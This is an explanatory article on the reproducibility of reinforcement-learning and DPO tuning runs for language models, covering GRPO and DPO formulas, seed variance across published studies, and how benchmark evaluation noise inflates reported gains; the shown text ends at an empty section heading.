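# Reproducibility of reinforcement and preference-tuning runs

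## What is a tuning run, and what does it mean to reproduce one?

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then tune it to follow instructions, write in a way people like, or get more math problems right. Much of this tuning uses reinforcement learning (RL) or preference tuning. In RL, the model writes responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. In preference tuning, the model trains on pairs of existing responses, with one response in each pair labeled as better.

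A tuning run is one complete training by reinforcement or preference tuning, from a fixed starting model to a final checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers who propose a new tuning method usually tune one copy of a model with it and another copy with an older method, the baseline, and report that theirs scores higher. They are drawing a conclusion about the methods from a handful of runs, so it matters what would happen if someone repeated those runs. Repeating a run can mean several things.

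### One reinforcement-learning run

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the loop that most current RL methods share. At each step, the training code draws a batch of prompts from a dataset, and the model generates responses to them, known as rollouts. Each rollout then gets a reward. In school mathematics, for example, a short program (a reward function) can compare the final answer with the known solution and return 1 or 0. Where no such check exists, as with the helpfulness of advice, a reward model, which is a separate network trained on preference judgements, scores the response. The code uses the rewards to compute advantages, which measure how far each response's reward is above or below the model's expected reward on that prompt. The optimizer then changes the weights to raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower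 that of tokens with a negative one. The next step uses new prompts and the updated model, and a run can go through thousands of such batches.

The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come at each token, and uses that prediction as the standard of comparison. This takes a lot of memory. For a model of 7 billion parameters, Lambert's *Lecture 4*, part of an accompanying course, counts four networks of about 14 gigabytes each: the model in training, the value function, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting model.

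GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and later used for its reasoning model R1, drops the value function. The model writes several rollouts for the same prompt, and the code compares them with each other:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

G is the number of rollouts for the prompt, r_i is the reward of rollout i, mean is the average reward of the group, and std is the standard deviation of those rewards, which measures how widely they spread around the average. A_i is the advantage, which is the same for every token in rollout i.

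If only the first of four rollouts is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The first reward is 0.75 above the mean and the others are 0.25 below it. The squared distances average (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. The correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If two of the four were correct, each correct one would get only 1.0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong, a bias Lambert points out. If all four rewards are equal, there is nothing to learn from the prompt, and code without a safeguard divides zero by zero.

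Two people can both run GRPO and still train on different numbers, because the standard deviation can be computed in two ways. The formula in Lambert's lecture divides the sum of the squared distances by G, as above. The code a slide later uses the standard-deviation function from PyTorch, the usual software library for training neural networks. That function divides by G − 1 by default, which makes the standard deviation 0.5 and the advantages 1.5 and −0.5. The advantages shrink by the same factor in every group of four, so the difference mostly rescales the update and probably does little harm.

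PPO and GRPO discourage large changes to a token's probability from a single batch. For each token, the code computes a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the rollout. The algorithms then maximize the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where clip holds ρ inside the given range and ε is typically 0.1 to 0.2. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in the correct rollout had probability 0.10 at generation and has 0.13 after a few updates. Its ratio is 1.3, above the limit of 1.2, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient for this batch. Clipping matters because developers often take several update steps on one batch before generating a new one.

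Most versions also penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. The code measures how far the current model's token probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy (the KL divergence), multiplies the result by a coefficient β, and subtracts it, in PPO usually from the reward and in GRPO from the objective. Without this penalty, training can move the model a long way from where it started to raise its score from a flawed reward model. The original GRPO method included the penalty, but Hugging Face's open-source library TRL sets β to 0 by default because several studies found the penalty inessential, according to the library's *GRPO Trainer* documentation.

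During the run, the framework (the software library that runs the method, such as TRL) writes a training log, a step-by-step record of measurements. TRL's log includes the average reward, the length of responses, the share of responses that hit the length limit, and the fraction of samples from groups in which every response received the same reward. It includes divergence from the starting model only when β is not zero. Because β is zero by default, a run with default settings leaves no record of how far the model drifted.

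### One preference run

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no rollouts and no separate reward model. Its data are triples: a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. For one such triple the loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y_c | x) / π₀(y_c | x) ) − log( π(y_r | x) / π₀(y_r | x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability under the frozen starting model. Log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researcher picks β, a positive number, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The loss for a batch is the average over its triples.

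The formula, derived in the DPO chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comes from the same goal as the RL loop, which is high reward with a penalty of β times the drift. This goal has an exact solution, a model whose probability for each response is the starting model's probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of preference data, the probability that a judge prefers one response to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The prompt term is the same for both responses, so it cancels, leaving the expression above inside σ.

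Suppose the starting model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. After some training, these become −39 and −41. The chosen response has gained 1 and the rejected one has lost 3, so the square bracket is 1 − (−3) = 4. With β = 0.1 that becomes 0.4, σ(0.4) is 0.599, and the loss is −log 0.599 = 0.513. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. A starting loss far from 0.693 in a DPO log is a good sign of a bug.

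An update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and is strongest for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so if the chosen response had lost 2 and the rejected one 6, the bracket would still be 4 and the loss still 0.513. Lambert warns of this in *Lecture 6* with a run on Olmo 1B, a small open model, where the gap widens although the chosen response can become less likely. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the model has improved.

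### How DPO came to work

The DPO loss takes four lines of code in that lecture. A Stanford group released DPO in May 2023, when many open groups were struggling to get RL from human feedback running at all, and such a short method looked like a solution. By Lambert's account, people didn't find the data and settings that made it work until about the autumn. Hugging Face changed opinions with Zephyr-β, which it built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and released in October.

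Much of the trouble lay in the learning rate, which sets how large a step each update takes. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that the researcher chooses rather than one learned in training. *RLHF progress*, a late-2023 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, gives Zephyr's learning rate as 5e-7 (0.0000005). That is 600 times smaller than the 3e-4 that practitioners would generally have started from, and low enough to look like a mistake. Lambert also suspected that the preference data, a set called UltraFeedback with ratings by GPT-4, had helped, but the post has no experiment that separates the two causes.

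In the summer of 2023, open groups had implemented DPO, but having code that ran was not evidence about the method's results. A method is validated when its implementation has reproduced a known result or has held up against a properly tuned baseline over repeated runs, though how strictly to apply this standard is a separate question. For open models, going from implementing DPO to validating it took several months of work on data and settings, with no change to the loss.

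### What enters a run

A rerun can differ from the original in any of the following:

- the starting model, along with the chat format that wraps each prompt
- the data, meaning prompts for RL and response pairs for DPO
- the reward function or reward model, in RL
- the hyperparameters, among them learning rate, batch size, β, ε, rollouts per prompt and length of training
- the code of the method itself
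- the libraries underneath it, each in some version
- the hardware, meaning the type and number of processors
- the seed

The seed is the number that initializes the random number generators. It determines the order of the data, the sampling of rollouts and any randomly initialized weights, such as the output layer of a PPO value function in some implementations. The recipe is what the experimenter means to hold fixed, which includes the method, data, starting model, settings and code. The seed is not part of the recipe because nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another.

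Published instructions rarely cover the whole list. In the *dpo guide* from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells access to training, the command for a DPO run specifies the log folder, starting model, dataset, chat format, learning rate and β. Many papers give less than that in one place. The command omits the seed, batch size and library versions, so anyone who runs it gets the current defaults.

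Holding everything on the list constant may still not reproduce the outcome. For speed, RL frameworks often generate rollouts with one piece of software (an inference engine) and compute updates with another. Hugging Face explains that the two are mathematically identical in theory but give different outputs because of rounding and hardware-specific shortcuts. Engines that return bit-for-bit the same results exist, but as of November 2025 they were substantially slower. RL is more sensitive to rounding differences than DPO because it generates its training data during the run. If a rounding difference flips one token, the rest of that rollout changes, and training on it produces a model that generates different rollouts. In DPO, the responses are fixed before the run begins, so rounding can slightly change the weights but not the data.

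### Three aims of reproduction

The strictest aim is to repeat a run exactly, using the same recipe, library versions, hardware and seed, and ending with the same weights. Engineers want this for tracing bugs, and it lets an outsider confirm that a published checkpoint came from the published code. An exact repeat can't show whether a run scored well because of a lucky seed, since it reuses that seed and gets the same score.

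A looser aim is to get a similar final score from the same recipe with a different seed and perhaps a different machine. Judging whether two scores are close requires knowing the seed variance, the spread of scores across seeds. Hugging Face's documentation for TRL makes a vaguer comparison. It gives a script that trains Qwen2.5, a half-billion-parameter model, for about a day on eight processors, but shows reward curves from the older Qwen2 and notes that the newer model's will be "qualitatively similar". That is enough for a tutorial, but a paper that claims a gain of two percentage points needs a more precise comparison.

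The widest aim is to reach the same conclusion with new code, models or data. Tülu 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is an early example. Its developers used Zephyr's DPO settings in a different codebase and on a different base model, Llama 2, at 70 billion parameters, ten times Zephyr's size. According to Interconnects, the first run worked. This is good evidence that the low learning rate was not specific to one setup, but weaker evidence of how much DPO improves a model, because there was only one run, which took several weeks. Both projects also trained on UltraFeedback and used GPT-4 as a judge for their main evaluations, so a bias in GPT-4's preferences would have inflated both sets of results.

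Exact repetition is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing methods. Suppose method A scores 62% and method B 60%, with one run each. Exact repeats will always return 62% and 60%, while fresh seeds might give 60% and 61%. A's advantage needs to recur when both recipes are rerun with enough seeds to distinguish the gap between the methods from the variation between seeds. That supports the claim that A beats B on this model with this data. Showing that A is better in general requires testing other models and data, preferably with code that someone else wrote.

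Repeating a run with new seeds also doesn't fix a badly tuned baseline. A group that tried DPO in June 2023 at the usual learning rate could have run it with twenty seeds, gotten poor results nearly every time, and wrongly reported that the method performs poorly.

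## How far apart do two runs of the same recipe land?

By 2017, researchers were measuring the effect of random seeds in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error to play a game or move a simulated robot. These networks are far smaller than language models, so repeating a run takes little compute. The size of the spread between runs in that field is weak evidence about language models, but the way the spread misled people is still relevant.

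### One algorithm that looked like two

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested four popular algorithms, including PPO, on simulated robots. In one experiment, they used TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, to train HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot rewarded for running forward. They trained it ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves within each group.

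Both groups of runs used the same recipe, but their averages looked like the results of different algorithms. A t-test, which estimates how often two groups from the same recipe would differ this much by chance, gave a p-value of 0.0016 averaged over training, or about once in 600 tries. Anyone who had labeled one group "baseline" and the other "new method" could have reported a highly significant improvement.

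The experiment tested only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so it proves that five seeds can mislead but not how often they do. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a follow-up on the statistics, every deep-RL paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and so did their own paper. Some groups had trained several runs and reported only the best.

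The spread also depended heavily on the task. Over five seeds, the 95% confidence interval for PPO's mean score ran from 1,920 to 4,165 on HalfCheetah, but only from 2,589 to 2,847 on Hopper. The first interval is almost nine times as wide. So PPO has no single seed variance, and there's no reason to expect one for GRPO.

*GzDRL* (2026) isolates the effect of the seed more cleanly, using a robot simulator that always responds identically to the same actions. Five PPO runs on a hovering task with the same seed produced identical learning curves, while the curves from five runs with different seeds spread widely. The hardware and all other settings were fixed, so the seed caused the whole spread. But the seed set both the network's initial weights and its random exploration, so the experiment can't show how much of the spread was there at the start and how much grew during training.

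### How reinforcement learning can amplify a small difference

There is good reason to expect small differences between RL runs to grow. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO use example responses that exist before the run begins, but RL trains the model on its own rollouts. If a good approach happens to appear early in a run and is reinforced, more of the later rollouts will use it, so it can be reinforced further. An otherwise identical run in which the approach didn't appear early will train on different rollouts.

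With GRPO we can put numbers on the first step, because a prompt is useful only when its rollouts earn different rewards. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaC-GRPO*, give the probability of this as

q = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

where p is the model's chance of solving the prompt and G is the number of rollouts. Suppose p is 0.05 and G is 8. Then q is 0.34, so about a third of runs learn something from this prompt on the first visit and the rest learn nothing. In a lucky group with one correct rollout, that rollout gets an advantage of √(G − 1) = 2.65, compared with 1.0 if half the group had been correct. If the resulting update raises p to 0.10, the lucky run has a 0.57 chance of a signal on its next visit, while the unlucky run still has 0.34.

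Other effects reduce the gap between runs. At p = 0.5, q is 0.99, so nearly every run learns from prompts of medium difficulty. Once a run solves a prompt almost every time, its groups are all correct and it stops improving on that prompt, which lets a slower run catch up. A batch can also hold hundreds of prompts, so luck on any one of them partly averages out. And language models start each run from the same pretrained weights, whereas the robots' networks start from random ones. The amplification mechanism is real, but we need repeated runs to find out whether it outweighs the damping over a full run, because the arithmetic covers only a single prompt.

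### Language-model studies with wide spreads

The clearest example of a wide spread in accuracy comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which uses about 4 billion of its 36 billion parameters on each token, to reason in Greek. They used LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of the full weights. After comparing several datasets, they reran one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions, a standard deviation (SD) of 4.4 percentage points. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions.

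They call training variance "roughly twice as large" as sampling error, the ±3.4 points of uncertainty from testing on a particular set of 1,000 questions. This seems to compare the 7.7-point range with the ±3.4, which are different kinds of quantity. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the sampling SD is 1.7. The seed SD, estimated at 4.4, is then about 2.5 times as large, and the seed variance is more than six times the sampling variance. The 4.4 is itself a very rough estimate, so I wouldn't put much weight on either ratio.

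Most of the drop occurred in logic, where the low run scored 35.6 and the others scored 56.2 and 54.0. If the overall score weights its three subjects equally, the average of mathematics and commonsense was between 85 and 88 in every run. The logic questions have three possible answers (true, false and unknown), and Kirouane and Petrocheilos traced the swings to how readily the model answers "unknown". In one configuration, a new seed cut the model's accuracy on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3%, with no change on the other two answers. The logic score averages over the three answers, so with equal subject weights, a 67-point fall on one of them lowers the overall score by 67/9, or about 7.5 points, which could account for almost the whole range. Other measurements varied little. All three runs reasoned in Greek, in traces of 132 to 152 words.

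Safety scores can also vary with the random seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on general instruction data with the safety questions removed, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes through the Dolly dataset, that share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

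That case apparently used responses generated at temperature 0.7, where the model picks its words partly at random, so the spread in scores reflects both training and sampling randomness. On 440 requests, sampling randomness can contribute an SD of at most 2 points, which would typically spread five scores over about 5 points. It probably doesn't explain the full 9-point spread, though that spread is also the widest of many. Every combination of model and data became substantially more harmful after fine-tuning, so one run would have been enough to notice the problem, but not to compare two remedies that differ by a few points.

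RL can also produce wide spreads between runs. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on competitive programming in chains of ten 20-step campaigns. Within a campaign, the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt typically rose quickly and then collapsed. GRPO ended at a mean of 20.7% over five seeds, with a 95% interval from 15.7% to 25.1%, which implies a between-run standard deviation of roughly 6 points.

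Adding a rule that stopped each campaign soon after its expected peak gave a mean of 17.0% over three seeds, with an interval from 0.0 to 28.1. Lin computed these intervals by bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the observed runs and recording the mean of each sample. With only three runs, a sample contains the lowest run all three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7%, and the same is true of the highest. The usual 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it stretches from the lowest score to the highest. If Lin used this version, the three scores were 0.0, 28.1 and, calculated from the mean, 22.9. That fits Lin's report that two seeds beat plain GRPO and one collapsed in the last campaign.

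### Language-model studies with narrow spreads

Other RL runs land close together. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with VEPO, their own variant that adds a reward for variety among correct solutions. They trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, with three seeds each. The score was the average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, with 32 sampled answers per problem. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.46 points for GRPO and 0.60 for VEPO at the smaller size, and 0.44 for GRPO and 0.40 for VEPO at the larger.

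The GRPO and VEPO runs used the same three seeds, so the methods can be compared seed by seed. VEPO's gains over GRPO were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points for the small model and 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 for the large one. For the small model, these gains have an SD of only 0.17. If the seed had affected each method independently, we would expect an SD of about 0.76 (the square root of 0.46² + 0.60²). So a seed that was good for GRPO also seems to have been good for VEPO. The order of the training data is a plausible cause, because it can stay the same under both methods, while the rollouts diverge after the first few updates. Three seeds are weak evidence for this, but the result counts against the idea that runs differ mostly because training amplifies chance differences in their rollouts.

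Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to solve Sudoku puzzles shown as images. Three runs of plain GRPO with different seeds produced models that solved 42.7%, 40.9% and 41.9% of 768 test puzzles, an SD of 0.9 percentage points. AdaC-GRPO, their method for choosing puzzles of suitable difficulty during training, had a mean about 16 points higher and an SD of 0.3 points. Seed variation this small could not plausibly reverse that comparison. For both methods, though, the run in the paper's main results was the highest-scoring of the three.

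The smallest gap in the group comes from Jerge, Pelczar and Downes (2026), in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels*. They did two 60-step GRPO runs on geometry problems with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model also used in the Sudoku study. The two runs differed by about 0.2 points when averaged across five benchmarks (10,038 questions in total), but by 1.6 points on a test of 601 geometry questions.

The table compares these results. Where a study gives only a range or an interval, the last column has a rough conversion to an SD, marked with ≈.

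| Study | Method | Model size | Seeds | Benchmark | Reported spread (points) | SD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised, LoRA | 36B, 4B active | 3 | 1,000 Greek questions | Range 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Fraser and colleagues | Supervised, LoRA | 1B | 5 | 440 unsafe requests | Range 9, widest case | ≈4 |
| Lin | GRPO, ten campaigns | 7B | 5 | Competitive programming | 95% interval of mean 15.7–25.1 | ≈6 |
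| Lin | GRPO with early stopping | 7B | 3 | Competitive programming | 95% interval of mean 0.0–28.1 | ≈15 |
| Li and colleagues | GRPO | 7B | 3 | 768 Sudoku puzzles | Range 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Li and colleagues | AdaC-GRPO | 7B | 3 | 768 Sudoku puzzles | Range 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Jerge and colleagues | GRPO | 7B | 2 | 601 geometry questions | Range 1.6 | ≈1.1 |
| Jerge and colleagues | GRPO | 7B | 2 | Five benchmarks, 10,038 questions | Range 0.2 | ≈0.1 |
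| Fu and colleagues | GRPO | 1.5B | 3 | Six mathematics benchmarks | SD 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Fu and colleagues | GRPO | 7B | 3 | Six mathematics benchmarks | SD 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Fu and colleagues | VEPO | 1.5B | 3 | Six mathematics benchmarks | SD 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fu and colleagues | VEPO | 7B | 3 | Six mathematics benchmarks | SD 0.40 | 0.40 |

None of these rows is a DPO run, and all the RL rows use rewards that a program can check, so these results are a poor guide to preference tuning or to RL with a reward model.

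### What might separate the cases

The gap between two runs' scores depends partly on the size of the test, even when both answer the same questions, because two equally good runs will get different questions right. If one run is right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions, the gap has a standard deviation of √(0.2/n), where n is the number of questions. That is 1.8 percentage points for 600 questions and 0.4 for 10,000.

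The Sudoku runs allow a direct check, because the models stay the same and only the number of puzzles changes. The first two GRPO seeds differed by 1.8 points, or 14 puzzles, over all 768 puzzles. On one difficulty tier with 82 puzzles, the same two runs scored 73.2% and 65.9%, a gap of 7.3 points, or six puzzles. The results from Jerge and colleagues fit the same pattern, although size is not the only difference between their tests, because the small one resembles the training data and the large one doesn't.

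Averaging over benchmarks also reduces the variation between runs. If seed effects on six benchmarks were independent and equally large, the SD of their average would be √6, or about 2.4, times smaller than the SD on each benchmark alone. The 0.44 points that Fu and colleagues found would then correspond to about 1.1 points on a single benchmark. Sampling 32 answers per problem also removes most of the random variation from generation. Their figure therefore can't be used as the margin of error for a paper that reports one answer per problem on one benchmark.

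But a larger test removes only the part of the spread that comes from individual questions. It wouldn't have helped with the Greek result, which was already an average over three subjects. If a run produces a model that answers "unknown" too often, the model will do so on 10,000 questions as well.

The spread between runs in the table doesn't consistently rise or fall with model size. The largest and smallest models both have among the widest spreads. Within a single study, Fu and colleagues found nearly the same SD for GRPO at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The large Greek model was a mixture of experts, and its small routing decisions might amplify differences between seeds, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave that question open.

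Length of training alone doesn't explain why the spreads in Fu and colleagues' runs and Lin's differ by a factor of more than ten, either. Both studies used GRPO and models of the same size, and Fu and colleagues trained for more than 150 steps, not far from the 200 in Lin's chains. I think a better candidate is how stable the scores were when they were measured. In Lin's runs, accuracy fell by about 17 points between the peak of a campaign and its end. When scores change that fast, a run that collapses a few steps earlier than another will end far below it, even if both follow the same general course. This remains a guess, because the two studies also differ in task, starting model and evaluation.

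Large seed effects don't require feedback, since supervised fine-tuning also produces wide spreads. Training on a model's own rollouts doesn't always cause them either, because GRPO runs have narrow spreads. Feedback could still be important when a run is unstable or correct rollouts are rare. Lin attributes the collapse to the model narrowing around brittle patterns that happened to earn reward, which is a form of feedback, but the experiments don't separate this from other causes. A direct test would train some copies of one starting model on their own rollouts and others on a fixed set of recorded rollouts, with several seeds for each group and the same benchmark. If feedback causes the spread, only the first group should drift apart over time.

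### When two or three seeds are too few

A standard deviation (SD) estimated from a handful of runs is very uncertain. If scores follow a normal distribution, each end of the 95% interval for the true SD is the measured SD multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of seeds.

| Seeds | Lower factor | Upper factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |

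Running two seeds gives us almost no information about the largest gap to expect between runs. A wide gap between the two can reveal a problem, but a narrow one may be a coincidence. Jerge and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own figures, which they call "variance indicators, not distributions".

Kirouane and Petrocheilos report a standard deviation (SD) of 4.4 for Greek across three seeds, with a confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7. The same calculation gives an interval of 0.2 to 2.8 for the SD of 0.44 that Fu and colleagues report. If the true SD were near 2.8, chance could easily produce a two-point gain when comparing one run of each method. Fu and colleagues found similar SDs in their four settings, which makes such a high value less likely, but the settings share seeds, so they aren't four independent estimates.

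The bell curve is a doubtful assumption where runs occasionally fail. The Greek scores look like two normal runs and one bad one, and the early-stopping runs in Lin probably do too. Suppose one run in ten fails badly. A set of three seeds will include no failures 73% of the time (0.9³), and the researcher will report a small spread in good faith. With five seeds, the figure is 59%. A researcher would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

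## How much of a reported gain comes from the evaluation?

The final checkpoint of a tuning run can get different scores even though its weights are fixed, because the score depends on which answers the model samples, the prompt, the length limit, the program that extracts the final answer, and the hardware. When a paper reports a gain, part of the difference between the scores before and after training can therefore come from the evaluation.

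### What 30 questions can measure

Many papers on RL for mathematics report scores on AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students with 30 questions a year. One question is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model answers each of n questions once and gets a fraction p right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of a benchmark score is the typical distance between the score and the accuracy the model would reach on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a model that scores 50% on 30 questions, the standard error is √(0.25/30) = 0.091, or 9.1 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 32% to 68%. With 500 questions, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

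This error comes from both the sampling of answers and the choice of questions. Let p_i be the model's chance of solving question i. Because the model samples its answers, its score varies even on a fixed set of n questions, with variance equal to the average of p_i(1 − p_i), divided by n. The choice of these 30 questions rather than another 30 adds a second variance, equal to the variance of the p_i divided by n. The two add up to p(1 − p)/n, where p is the mean of the p_i. Averaging over K answers per question divides the first variance by K but does not change the second.

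*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that let us split the error for a real model into variation between rounds of answers and variation from the choice of questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with an SD of 4.8 points over ten rounds of answers. The formula gives a total error of 8.3 points for one round, and subtracting the variances leaves 6.7 points for the choice of questions.

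| Answers per question | Error from sampling answers (points) | Error from choice of questions (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Even sampling 64 answers per question, as DeepSeek did for its reported scores, removes less than a fifth of the total error. That is enough to support a claim about performance on AIME 2024, but a claim about mathematical ability needs more questions. When two models are tested on the same questions, some of the error from the choice of questions cancels, because hard questions tend to be hard for both. A paired significance test can use this.

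### One model, many scores

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, on AMC 2023 (40 questions from an easier competition) and on MATH-500 (500 competition problems). They first varied only the seed for sampling answers, 20 times per model. Scores moved by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. The researchers report an SD of 5 to 15 points, but independent answers to AIME's 30 questions can't have a true SD above 9.1, so the 15 is probably the difference between the lowest and highest scores. They recommend running tests this small at least ten times.

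Decoding settings control how the model picks each token. Temperature sets how random the choice is, and top_p limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total. After averaging over seeds, varying the temperature from 0 to 1 changed accuracy by up to 15 points, and varying top_p changed it by up to 8. The length limit also had a large effect, because a model that runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer gets the question wrong. Published evaluations differed on all these settings. Some groups allowed about 3,000 tokens and others 32,768, and the number of answers per question ranged from 1 to 64.

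Instruction-tuned models were most accurate with their own chat format and a request suited to mathematics. Base models, which have had only pretraining, can do better with the bare question. Giving both kinds of model the same prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since the prompt may suit only one of them.

Chance in sampling answers could explain much of the variation attributed to hardware. One of the Open-RS models, 1.5-billion-parameter models that an independent group tuned with RL, varied by up to 8 points on AIME across five computing clusters, and a 7-billion-parameter model varied by 6. If each cluster's score was an average over ten rounds of answers, as in most of the experiments, sampling alone would typically put 3 to 6 points between the highest and lowest of five scores. Hardware may well matter, but by less than 8 points. Chance could also explain the differences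 between two evaluation programs. One model scored 26.6% with both programs, and a second scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. That gap is 4.5 points, although the paper's text gives such differences as 1 to 2. Each score came from only three rounds of answers, so chance could produce a gap of either size.

These results are a reason to test the starting model and the tuned model on the same machine with the same software, to set an output limit long enough for both to finish their answers, and to publish the raw answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues also advise tuning temperature and top_p separately for each model. That is only safe on questions outside the test, since otherwise each model gets the settings that happened to score well on the test by chance.

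### Which gains survived

After measuring the sources of variation, they re-evaluated published models on six mathematics benchmarks. They ran every model on the same type of rented processor with the same software, generating ten rounds of answers on the small benchmarks and three on the others. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
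| **R1-Distill-1.5B (start)** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start)** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B (start)** | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
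| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and a third competition benchmark. On re-evaluation, their three models beat the starting model by 0.2 to 2.6 points on AIME 2024, which is within the noise. Of the RL models built on R1-Distill-1.5B, only DeepScaleR still showed an improvement across benchmarks that Hochlehnert and colleagues consider robust.

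They may judge the models in between too harshly. They argue that the gains fall inside the range of scores the starting model gets from different seeds, but that range describes single rounds of answers, and an average of ten rounds is much more precise. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 times the error from answer sampling, so sampling probably doesn't explain it. The better argument against STILL-3 is that its gains on the other tests are small, at 1.7 points each on AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

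The gains from RL on base models held up better. Oat-Zero scored 15 points higher on MATH-500 than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's base model for mathematics, but Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored higher still. Open Reasoner Zero beat the instruction-tuned version of its starting model on five of the six benchmarks. It scored 31.6% against 34.9% on the sixth, a set of science and mathematics problems named Minerva, so the paper's claim of a large margin on every benchmark isn't quite right. Supervised training on the reasoning of larger models did better than most RL. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025.

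Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that RL models overfit, because they score lower on the newer AIME 2025. The starting models score lower on it too, so comparing gains is fairer. DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025, which shows no sign of overfitting. LIMR gained 10.0 points on the 2024 exam but lost 0.9 on the 2025 one, and random variation in the sampled answers is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

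All of these models are from early 2025 or earlier and have at most 7 billion parameters, so the list of surviving methods is of limited use now. The sampling arithmetic applies to any model, although scores vary less when they are close to 100%. At 95% accuracy on 30 questions, the standard error is 4.0 points.

### When the starting model scores too low

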